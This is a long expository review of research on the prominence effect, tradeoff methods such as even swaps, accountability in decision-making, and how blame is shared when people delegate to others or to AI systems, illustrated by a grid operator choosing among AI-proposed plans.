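The same method can uncover preferences that people do not express, or do not know they have. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (2020), Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues gave people eight pairs of medical projects in two large studies. In the first study, 1,007 people at two Swedish university campuses filled in missing figures, such as how many men one project would have to save to be as good as one that saved 100 women. At least a month later, participants chose between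 the projects they had matched.

Participants tended to choose the projects that helped children over adults, compatriots over foreigners, existing patients over future ones, and patients who had not contributed to their own illness over those who had. They also favored treatments with no risk of a harmful side effect. Most strikingly, between 88% and 95% of participants treated men and women as equally valuable when matching, but more than 80% helped the women when they had to choose.

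A person who thinks 100 men and 100 women are equally worth saving can break the tie by picking the women without going against her own values. But if most people break it the same way, a health service that made hundreds of such choices would treat fewer men, which few of its staff would have endorsed in advance. It is also unclear whether the matching answers were more honest than the choices. Writing "100" for both sexes is easy to defend, and forced choice didn't allow an equal answer. The desire for a justifiable response could therefore have shaped the matching answers as much as the choices.

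### Is justification the cause?

Slovic thought that people take the option that is better on the prominent attribute because this choice is easy to explain to themselves and others. His best evidence is a study of 11 colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute. He asked them to imagine hiring either a faster typist or a neater one, assuming that these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten chose the neater typist. One of them explained that other people would see the quality of the work but would not know how quickly it had been typed. Slovic had not told them beforehand that they would have to explain their choices, so they did not choose with that in mind.

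Nobody in this study had to fill in a figure, so it also helps test whether the effect comes from faulty matching. By the compatibility principle, someone who fills in a cost should give extra weight to cost. She would then undervalue safety when matching, and her later choice of the safer option might be more accurate than her match. This could explain part of the medical and highway results, but not the gift package results, because both attributes there were in dollars. Slovic also varied which figure was missing. In another experiment, he had 14 smokers map out which combinations of cigarettes and money they considered equal, without filling in figures and with real prizes at stake. Five did this too inconsistently to be included. Of the other nine, five clearly favored whichever combination had more money, and one favored cigarettes.

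Another possible explanation for the typist study's results is that people never accepted that the two candidates were equal. Slovic's institute interviewed six more typists, and five chose the neater candidate. One of the five said that neatness suggested intelligence, then that the neater typist would bring more imagination to the job. Each time, the interviewer reminded her that the two were equal. The sixth refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin.

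Tie-breaking is harder to dismiss. If two options are equal to someone, she loses nothing by taking the safer one, and a rule for such cases is sensible. Slovic himself suggested that people might turn to justifiability only when nothing else settles the choice. The highway problem counts against this, because nobody had made the two programs equal, but it is open to the objection about faulty matching. The typist study avoids that objection, but tie-breaking could still explain its result. Together, the two studies make the prominence effect hard to explain away, though neither rules out both explanations on its own.

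Some evidence suggests that the prominence effect does not require a choice. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people also favored the option with more of the prominent attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred it. They favored it less when matching or stating a value in money, and ratings fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins conclude that qualitative questions prompt qualitative reasoning, such as asking which option is better on what matters most, while numerical questions make people work out a tradeoff. People can reason qualitatively without thinking about how to defend their answer.

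Attention is another possible explanation. In his 2015 dissertation, *Preference Construction under Prominence*, Evangelidis studied people deciding how much aid to give after natural disasters. They considered the number of survivors in need more important than the number of deaths, but based their giving on deaths because they thought those figures were more reliable. He also found that people rely less on the prominent attribute when one option dominates another or lies in the middle of the set. An operator leaning towards Plan B because it is safer might therefore move back to Plan A if a slightly worse copy of A were added to the list. As with the attraction effect, either justification or attention could explain this.

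Researchers who favor justification as the explanation do not always separate it from attention, and Persson and colleagues name both as possible causes. Most of the evidence also comes from questionnaires where nobody would judge participants for their answers, so if participants were justifying their choices, it was mainly to themselves. A more direct test would compare private choices with choices made before an audience, as Simonson did for the attraction effect. Until then, justification is a plausible cause of the effect, but the effect itself is much better established.

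### From typists to national security

Slovic suggested early on that governments might behave in the same way. If a government hesitated long between an alliance better for trade and one better for defence, he thought an observer could predict with a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 that it would choose defence. He based this estimate on students' judgments of athletes, tires and gift packages.

*Countering the Prominence Effect* (Delaney and Slovic, 2019) develops the idea for lawyers who advise American officials. Delaney and Slovic suggest that leaders may sincerely value the lives of people in other countries and still fail to protect them from mass killing, because putting national security first is easier to defend to Congress and the public. They think officials are probably unaware of this, since security draws their attention away from other aims. They also cite findings that people try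 to meet their need for safety before they attend to their moral image.

Delaney and Slovic rightly call this a hypothesis. The laboratory effect is a gap between two measurements of the same tradeoff, and for historical decisions we normally have only one. They mention the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody had asked President Truman beforehand how many Japanese civilians' lives he would trade for an American soldier's. A president who condemns a genocide and sends no troops may be giving security more weight than he intended. He may also doubt that troops would help, fear losing an election, or never have valued foreign lives as highly as he claimed.

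The flexibility of "security" is a further problem. Delaney and Slovic point out that preventing a state from collapsing can reduce terrorism, so an official could cite security in favor of intervening too. If either decision can count as putting security first, the historical record cannot disprove the hypothesis. A fairer test would have serving officials state their exchange rates in imaginary crises and then, some weeks later, choose between policies. The crises would still be imaginary, but the participants would have made real decisions of this kind.

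### Fixing the rate before the plans arrive

Before the AI systems send her anything, an operator who wants to avoid the effect could decide how much of one attribute she would give up for another. A rule like "safety comes first" would not be enough. Slovic describes Zero Defects, a quality campaign that more than 12,000 firms adopted. As quality rose in many of them, output fell and deadlines slipped, and a high percentage of the firms dropped the campaign. They had treated quality as the main goal without deciding what they would give up for it.

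She should begin with units and realistic ranges, for example benefits between 0 and 100 and failure risks between 0% and 5%. She can ask herself how much benefit she would give up to reduce the risk by one percentage point, and how much extra risk she would accept for ten more units of benefit. If the two answers imply different rates, she has not settled the tradeoff. She should also choose between a few invented plans, because matching questions like these might lead her to undervalue safety if used alone. If her choices imply a higher value for safety than her matching answers did, she can look at both figures and decide which she stands by. She then writes the rate down, and her supervisor keeps a copy.

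When the plans arrive, she applies the rate to all of them. If she changes the rate, she judges every plan again by the new one.

### Even swaps

A single rate is too crude if a percentage point of risk matters more to the chooser near zero than at 5%. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published a more flexible method, even swaps, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998. The chooser lists how each option does on each attribute and removes any option that another dominates. She then changes one option to match another on one attribute, and adjusts a second attribute so that the changed option is as good to her as before. She can ignore an attribute once the options are equal on it, and she continues until one option dominates.

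Suppose Plan A has a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of failure, and needs 12 repair crews on standby, while Plan B has a benefit of 60 and a 1% chance of failure, and needs 8 crews. The operator decides that needing four fewer crews is worth 5 units of benefit and that the lower risk is worth 20.

| Stage | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Benefit 100, risk 5%, 12 crews | Benefit 60, risk 1%, 8 crews |
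| After swapping crews for benefit | Benefit 95, risk 5%, 8 crews | No change |
| After swapping risk for benefit | Benefit 75, risk 1%, 8 crews | No change |

The altered Plan A is equal to Plan B on risk and crews and has 15 more units of benefit. She considers the real Plan A just as good as the altered one, so she should approve the real Plan A. She doesn't have to decide whether safety is more important than savings in general.

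The method is easy to abuse because she makes the swaps with both plans in front of her. If she already wants B, she can say that the lower risk is worth 36 units instead of 20, and B will win by one. Settling the main rates beforehand makes it harder to do this, whether deliberately or not. An AI system could also calculate that the two plans are equal when the whole reduction in risk is worth 35 units, and ask her whether she would really give up more than that for it.

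### Evidence that the methods change choices

There is little direct evidence that either method changes what people approve. In the medical experiments, participants saw their own prices on the page and still overwhelmingly chose the safer treatment, so stating a valuation is not enough to make people neutral. Their choice did not contradict their valuations, though, because their prices had made the two treatments equal in value. Persson and colleagues propose asking how much more expensive the safer treatment must be before people give it up. Someone who still chose it at twice her own price would be overriding her valuation, and researchers could then test whether a written rate prevents this.

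Practice in pricing differences affected whether Dhar's students chose, but this is not evidence that it would change which option they chose. The even swaps method can also introduce errors. In 2016, Tuomas Lahtinen and Raimo Hämäläinen reported that the order of the swaps can affect which option wins, because small biases in successive swaps add up. An operator could check for this by repeating the swaps in a different order.

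England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, long judged treatments against a published range of £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. Helen Dakin and her colleagues found in 2015 that cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of its decisions, so the institute evidently did not ignore cost when health was at stake. However, a treatment had to cost about £40,000 per additional healthy year before the institute was as likely to reject it as to recommend it. Its committees may have had good reasons to exceed the range, such as the severity of a disease, and nobody can observe what they would have decided without a published range. But because the range was public, outsiders could measure how far the decisions departed from it.

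## Does accountability correct choices or distort them?

The committees that decide which treatments England will fund know that outsiders can compare their decisions with a published range. The four views disagree about how people respond when they know others can check their decisions. Knowing this could make the operator look harder for her own mistakes, or it could push her towards whatever is easiest to justify, as happened with Simonson's students when they expected their class to judge them.

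Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). They define accountability as the expectation, stated or unstated, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, but not always for the better.

### When people question their own reasoning

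Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically under these conditions:

- They learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion. Someone who has not yet picked a plan can still look for the weaknesses in each one.
- They do not know what the audience thinks. If they did, they could simply agree with it, whereas now they must prepare for objections from several directions.
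- The audience wants an accurate judgment. One that wants loyalty or reassurance gives people a motive to supply that instead.
- The audience asks how they decided, not whether things turned out well. People can control their reasoning, but not the weather.
- The audience is reasonably well informed, so a poor argument will not satisfy it.
- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. People who find the questions insulting tend to resist them.

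The operator always knows that she may have to explain herself, so she meets the first condition if she reads the plans with an open mind. An inquiry after a blackout would probably fail several others, because she can guess that its members will care most about blackouts, they will want to know why the plan failed, and they may know less about grids than she does. The list leaves out how much each condition matters and what to expect when only some hold.

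In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that the effect of having to explain an opinion depended on whether people knew their audience's views and whether they had already committed to a position. Participants who knew the audience's views and had not committed themselves moved their own opinions towards the audience's. Those who did not know its views thought more self-critically and considered more sides of the issue. Those who had taken a position before learning they would have to explain it spent most of their effort defending it.

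Even self-critical thought can make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details pulled predictions towards the middle (the dilution effect), especially among people who expected to justify their answers. These people may have been trying to use all the information they were given. AI systems can easily produce plans dozens of pages long, and incidental details could lead a conscientious operator to give too little weight to a clear difference in risk.

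### Agreeing with the audience and defending the past

Professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement among account, research and creative staff from real agencies. Accountable staff sometimes emphasized whatever information was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The best-known evidence that people defend past decisions comes from a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw. Business students imagined giving $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave it about $13 million more, while every other group gave the previously funded division less than $10 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment, but later studies have not reproduced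 it consistently. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered study.

If the effect is real, an operator can become committed to a plan before she formally approves it. Suppose she asks an AI system to revise Plan A three times and tells colleagues it is coming along well. If her supervisor then asks her to justify the final version, she is likely to defend Plan A because she has already formed an opinion.

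### A drug that saves more people than it harms

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, a decision much like approving a risky plan. They varied the risk of side effects, the size of the benefit, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their answer. In the most relevant cases, the drug would save many more lives than it took.

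People were more willing to accept a drug with lower risks and greater benefits. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. If such a drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision and to pass it to someone else.

In this study, accountable people's reluctance to accept risk depended on whether the drug was already on the market. A National Academies chapter therefore describes the result too broadly when it cites the study as evidence that accountability makes people averse to risk. The equivalent for the operator would be to tolerate a risk already present on the grid but refuse the same risk if Plan A introduced it.

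Accountable participants in the difficult cases also thought about the problem in more complex ways, recognising several considerations and relating them to one another. This thinking went together with delaying the decision and passing it on to others, although on the hopeful view it should improve decisions. A supervisor may take an operator's balanced, thoughtful memo asking for another week as a sign of good judgment, when the operator would have approved the plan if they had not expected to explain the decision.

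Tetlock and Boettger are cautious about calling this a bias, since a choice that looks irrational within one ethical framework can be reasonable within another. A participant could object on principle to a drug that kills some people to save others. But that principle should apply whether or not participants have to explain their choices, unless having to explain reminds them of principles they already hold.

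The researchers think that two causes, the wish to avoid blame and loss aversion (the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain), reinforce each other. An earlier experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had suggested that accountability makes people less loss averse. But *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no effect in three experiments, the last of which closely followed Vieider's with almost twice as many participants. If accountability does not change how people feel about losses, the wish to avoid blame is the more likely reason accountable participants held back. This inference is uncertain because standard tests of loss aversion concern a person's own money, not harm to patients.

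### Judging the reasoning or the result

A supervisor can judge the operator on how she decided (process accountability) or on what happened afterwards (outcome accountability). For many years, most laboratory evidence favored process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly and pay closer attention.

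In one of these, a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, people estimated how likely it was that others held particular attitudes. Process accountability made their estimates better calibrated, meaning that statements they rated as 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball player to get a hit, which adds pressure without telling him how to do it.

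Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, looked for ways to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. Three worked best: making a bad result less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of the outcome. The last finding became a standard argument for process accountability.

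The reported effect of accountability on escalating commitment has not replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger manipulation than the original. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests that process accountability reduces escalation more in the later stages of a project, which might explain why some experiments miss the effect, but not why a close copy of the original did. The failed replications do not affect the advice about minimum targets, so an operator could still decide beforehand what result would make her stop Plan A.

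The benefit may also depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) compared simple tasks, in which each piece of evidence counts separately, with configural tasks, in which the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the simple tasks but not in the configural ones. They explain that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis but does little for judgments made by taking in a case as a whole. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested both kinds of task and found no benefit in either.

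Another experiment that Patil and colleagues cite poses a particular problem for anyone who wants to review an approver's reasoning. Jerel Slaughter and co-authors found in 2006 that people under pressure to justify their procedures could fall for the attraction effect, changing how much weight they gave each attribute when an inferior option was present.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparisons were fair. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what the researchers considered a good procedure, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees normally have a checklist from their organisation and can protect themselves by following it, even when it is inadequate. The experiments may also have shown more respect to people judged on process, which could explain part of the apparent advantage of process accountability. These people usually expected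 an interview about their thinking, which could make them feel that their views mattered, while in some studies people judged on outcomes received only a bonus for being right.

### Ten months of forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, randomly assigning 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether Ebola would reach an EU member state by a certain date. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting. Some participants were then accountable only for their accuracy, others only for their process, and the rest for both equally.

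Half of the process score counted activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each participant's written explanations were.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 75% to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question would score 0.125 (0.25² + 0.25²). The table gives the score of each group's average forecast and the probability that would earn the same score if a forecaster always gave it to the correct answer. The last column shows how often reading an explanation led another forecaster to change a prediction.

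| Judged on | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer | Explanations that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The forecasters judged on accuracy did best, and their lead over those judged on process (d = 0.23) grew during the season. Chang and colleagues suggest that the forecasters judged on accuracy were freer to experiment and drop methods that were not working. The difference was smaller between individuals than between group averages. A typical forecaster judged on process scored only 0.018 worse, and on a second measure of accuracy there was no significant difference. People judged on accuracy also learned their scores about three times a month, whereas those judged on process saw which events had happened but received a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after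 the season ended. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better feedback rather than from knowing how they would be judged.

In a separate comparison, there was a larger gap between forecasters held accountable for their accuracy (0.282) and forecasters not held accountable for anything (0.411). This evidence is weaker because the second group also received no training or feedback. Training cannot explain the gap, since untrained forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did as well as trained ones, but feedback could.

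As the last column of the table shows, people judged on process wrote the most persuasive explanations, but when readers changed their forecasts in response, their accuracy improved no more than it did with other people's explanations. Rewarding approvers for well-written reasons may therefore make their writing more persuasive without improving the plans they choose.

The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well. Its forecasters faced over a hundred questions with clear answers, and their predictions didn't affect whether the events happened. The operator makes fewer decisions, and if she refuses Plan A, she never learns whether it would have worked.

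### Answering for a decision made with a machine

Accountability can make people check a machine more carefully. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which people did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss problems the aid had missed or to follow its bad advice. In an earlier simulator study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and others, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general.

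Pressure to be right can also make people reject good advice. In a 1986 study, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a simple rule that produced the correct answer about 70% of the time. People with incentives to be accurate used the rule less and did worse than people without them. The incentives did encourage a search for better methods, and Patil and colleagues present the study as a sign that outcome accountability has this effect. Similarly, an operator who knows that an AI system's ranking is wrong three times in ten may override it to avoid those errors, but end up making more errors than the system would have.

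In 2021, Zana Buçinca and co-authors found that people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when the software made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the recommendation. But a person who has already chosen is most likely to defend her choice when someone asks about it. The operator could reduce both risks by committing only to her aims and the rate of exchange between them before she reads the plans.

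These studies mostly concern advice that is right or wrong, but the operator's tradeoff between benefit and risk has no provably correct answer. Accountability may help her notice that the AI system has underestimated Plan A's chance of failure, yet still leave her inclined towards Plan B after the estimate is corrected.

### What an approver should answer for

With the invented figures, judging her by failures would be a mistake. If one operator approves Plan A in 20 independent decisions and another approves Plan B in 20, the first has a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰) and the second an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). Yet the first will produce the larger total benefit about 77% of the time. A supervisor who counts failures will usually prefer the second operator, who chose worse. Even a supervisor who adds up total benefit will prefer the second operator nearly a quarter of the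 time.

Reviewers who judge results would do better to score the operator's forecasts against them. The operator can estimate the chance of failure and expected benefit of each plan she approves, and reviewers can score those estimates over many decisions. She then has no reason to avoid Plan A just because it fails more often, since a failure she rated at 5% counts little against her if about one in twenty such plans fail. The tournament supports this kind of outcome accountability, although it tested forecasts, not choices between plans.

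Accurate forecasts do not guarantee a good choice, so somebody also has to check that the plan she approved serves the aims she recorded. That reviewer should tell her about the review before she reads the plans, keep any preference among them private, and ask for the best case against her choice. The reviewer should also read her comparison before the result is known, because a blackout could make sound reasoning look careless. Prat warns about reviewers who treat a choice as a sign of ability, which suggests hiding which plan she approved until the reviewer has judged the comparison.

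This combination is more likely to move an approver towards the best plan than blame for failures is, but that conclusion deserves moderate confidence at most. The case for judging process can no longer rely on one of its main experiments, and the case for judging forecasts depends heavily on a single tournament. The drug study gives a better-founded reason to worry about the usual arrangement, in which people answer for the harm a new plan causes but not for the harm it would have prevented. A process review could easily repeat that mistake. If its checklist requires the operator to consider the dangers of acting but not the dangers of refusing, she can satisfy it completely by choosing Plan C.

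## Does an adviser or an algorithm take the blame?

Instead of preparing for a review, the operator could pass the three plans to her supervisor, or approve whichever plan the AI system ranks first and say afterwards that she followed its advice. People may do this to shed responsibility, but it works only if others then blame them less. Otherwise, they have given up their own judgment and are still held responsible. Most studies have measured either what choosers do or how observers react, so some results that seem to conflict are about different questions.

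### Passing the decision to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured both in a game for real money. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and the second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the other two could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. The table shows the average number of points this player took after an unfair split.

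| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the first player could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The first player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another person spared the first player about 70% of the punishment, and many first players seem to have expected this. When nobody could punish them, 17% delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. Each version had only about 35 first players, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the punishers did not become stricter with people who delegated.

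Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility by how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad result. A punisher with accurate expectations would have put the chance of an unfair split at 39% before anyone moved, and at 40% once the first player delegated. The second player raised it to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so by this measure he should have borne about 98% of the punishment, but he bore 75%. The punishers may have expected more second players to be unfair than actually were, or they may have objected to the delegation itself. The measure still predicted punishment better than measures based on the unfairness of the result or on the players' intentions.

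The first player was enriching himself at the punishers' expense, so he is a poor model for an operator weighing benefit against risk for a city. Mary Steffel and two colleagues studied a situation closer to the operator's in experiments published in 2016. People delegated choices for others more often than choices for themselves, but only to someone who could take responsibility, whether or not that person was an expert. They were no more likely to postpone the choice or toss a coin, which would have left them responsible. Someone who mainly wanted a better decision would have cared more about expertise.

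Steffel and Williams traced the same motive more directly to anticipated regret than to expected disappointment when people chose for themselves. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined disliking an ice cream. They rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7 if they had picked the flavor and 4.5 if they had asked the server to pick, while their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.7 to 3.3. They therefore expected delegation to reduce their responsibility but not remove it.

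The eight main experiments also suggest that delegation has a benefit, because people who could delegate were less likely to opt out of a hard choice and get nothing. If a control room forbids operators to refer decisions upwards, they may therefore choose Plan C more often.

### Delegating to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people delegated a moral decision to AI more readily than to a person. This is surprising if people delegate to pass on responsibility, because an AI system cannot lose its job or apologise to an inquiry. Participants chose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could delegate the choice to another participant and others to an AI system. In the first study, of 800 participants, 17% delegated to AI and 7% to a person. In the second, of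 about 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 28% and 18%.

People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, particularly when they had delegated to AI. The evidence that they delegated to avoid responsibility is mixed. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to AI from 26% to 30%, as one would expect if that were the motive, but lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the few who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second.

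Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people persuaded themselves to trust the AI. Participants rated AI's ability to make moral decisions higher when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the donation was hypothetical (d = 0.17). Participants who could delegate only to a person showed no such difference. The effect is small, though, and some participants may sincerely believe that AI is better at comparing charities.

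Managers in another experiment preferred having a person to blame rather than an AI system. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers to imagine running a business that made walking aids. Each received a deliberately poor sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system and could adjust it. If actual sales differed from the manager's final forecast by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification. Some managers could avoid this by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged.

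| Adviser | Average adjustment if the manager had to justify a miss | Average adjustment if leaving the forecast alone was an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI system | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Managers did not use the excuse with the AI system, even though the experiment's rules made it just as valid. Aschauer and colleagues think that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an algorithm as the one to blame. Managers who felt more socially comfortable dealing with the AI system adjusted its forecast less.

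This result is fragile because the difference between human and AI advisers just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and one group had only 23 managers. In addition, 82 of the original 225 participants were excluded based on test questions. This left 87 managers without the excuse and 56 with it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

If both studies are right, their results may differ because the managers expected a board to judge them, whereas the donors had to satisfy only themselves. An AI system could make people feel better about a decision without giving them much of an excuse to offer others. But the audience cannot be the whole explanation, because Aschauer and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment in which people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to software.

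### Feeling less responsible for a machine's work

People who approve AI plans usually keep the final decision, but they can still feel that it is not really theirs. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Participants had seven seconds to pick one of up to six actions or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some people with all six and others with four, two or one. The last situation ended in a crash whatever they did.

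People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ from one another. Participants could always refuse, but they did so less than 2% of the time, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone. The operator is in a better position because refusing a single AI plan would leave the grid running as before. But if she finds Plan C unacceptable, a system that sends her only Plan A may weaken her sense of responsibility in the same way. Adding Plan B would probably restore it if B were a serious alternative.

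How an organisation describes its AI system may also matter. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisations listed AI agents on charts of staff or workflow. About a week later, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to find errors in five documents. The documents were identical, but some managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from a human employee called Alex, and others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3.

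Among the 813 managers analysed, describing the writer of the drafts as an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose employers already put AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers believed an AI employee had written the drafts, their accuracy score fell by 7 points from 44 out of 100. They assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 percentage points more to the AI system. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to request another review, even though an unnecessary request would count against them.

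Published summaries make the finding sound more general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the same 9-point and 8-point shifts, and an 18% drop in the errors managers found, without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune (2026) also omits the subgroup, and quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, comparing the behavior to "passing the buck". If 23% of the managers in the analysis came from such organizations, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 per label.

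Wiles and colleagues found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern. These figures come from a March 2026 draft, and HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a new version appeared in July. The label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, so a control room would lose little if it kept calling its planning system a tool.

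People can also feel that an AI employee is accountable for its mistakes when nobody can hold it to account. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that a mistake by the AI was the technology's fault, but admitted that nobody would give it a poor performance review. If the operator thinks this way about Plan A, she may check it less carefully, even though the inquiry will still summon her.

### How observers judge people who follow or override AI

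Legal scholars have worried that a judge who follows an algorithm can blame it for a mistake, while a judge who overrides it will look reckless. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two preregistered experiments with representative samples of Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The judge had either decided alone, followed advice to grant probation, or overridden advice to send the driver to prison. The advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

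In the first experiment, 2,765 people rated how much they blamed the judge. Following the algorithm raised the judge's blame by 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone, and overriding it raised the blame by 6%. These effects were small, and the difference between following and overriding was not significant. Whether the adviser was human also made no significant difference. In the second experiment, with about 1,400 people, neither increase was significant. Respondents blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

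The second experiment suggests why following advice gave no protection from blame. Some respondents blamed the judge more because they thought the judge had handed over a decision that was the judge's to make. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is not very robust. They also found that respondents who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than those who trusted experts least did. An operator who overrides an AI system may therefore be blamed more by a panel of engineers than by the public.

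Other studies have found that people hold an AI adviser less responsible than a human one. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that the adviser and decision-maker were equally responsible. When someone had followed selfish advice, people rated a human adviser at 37.8 and an AI adviser at 35.7, so they held the decision-maker mostly responsible in both cases. The two-point difference was statistically significant but did not affect punishment. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people attributed several kinds of responsibility more to humans than to AI in bail decisions, whether the human or AI advised a judge or decided alone.

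The response scale can affect the conclusion. If respondents have to divide responsibility between an AI system and a human, anything they assign to the system reduces the human's share. Ozer and colleagues asked about each party separately, so respondents could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. An inquiry can likewise criticise both the company that built a planning system and the operator who approved its plan.

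Working with AI seemed to increase the blame a human received in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 1,801 people considered an imaginary lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no evidence of which member was at fault. They held a human member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI system instead of a person. They thought the AI system had less autonomy, which helped to explain the difference. The researchers did not preregister the studies.

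This conflicts less with the experiments on judges than it might seem to. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, who could plausibly have caused the mistake and shared the blame. They did not test whether someone who uses AI receives more blame than someone who works alone. An operator who replaces a human planner with an AI system may lose someone to share the blame with, even if the AI system does not itself add to the operator's blame.

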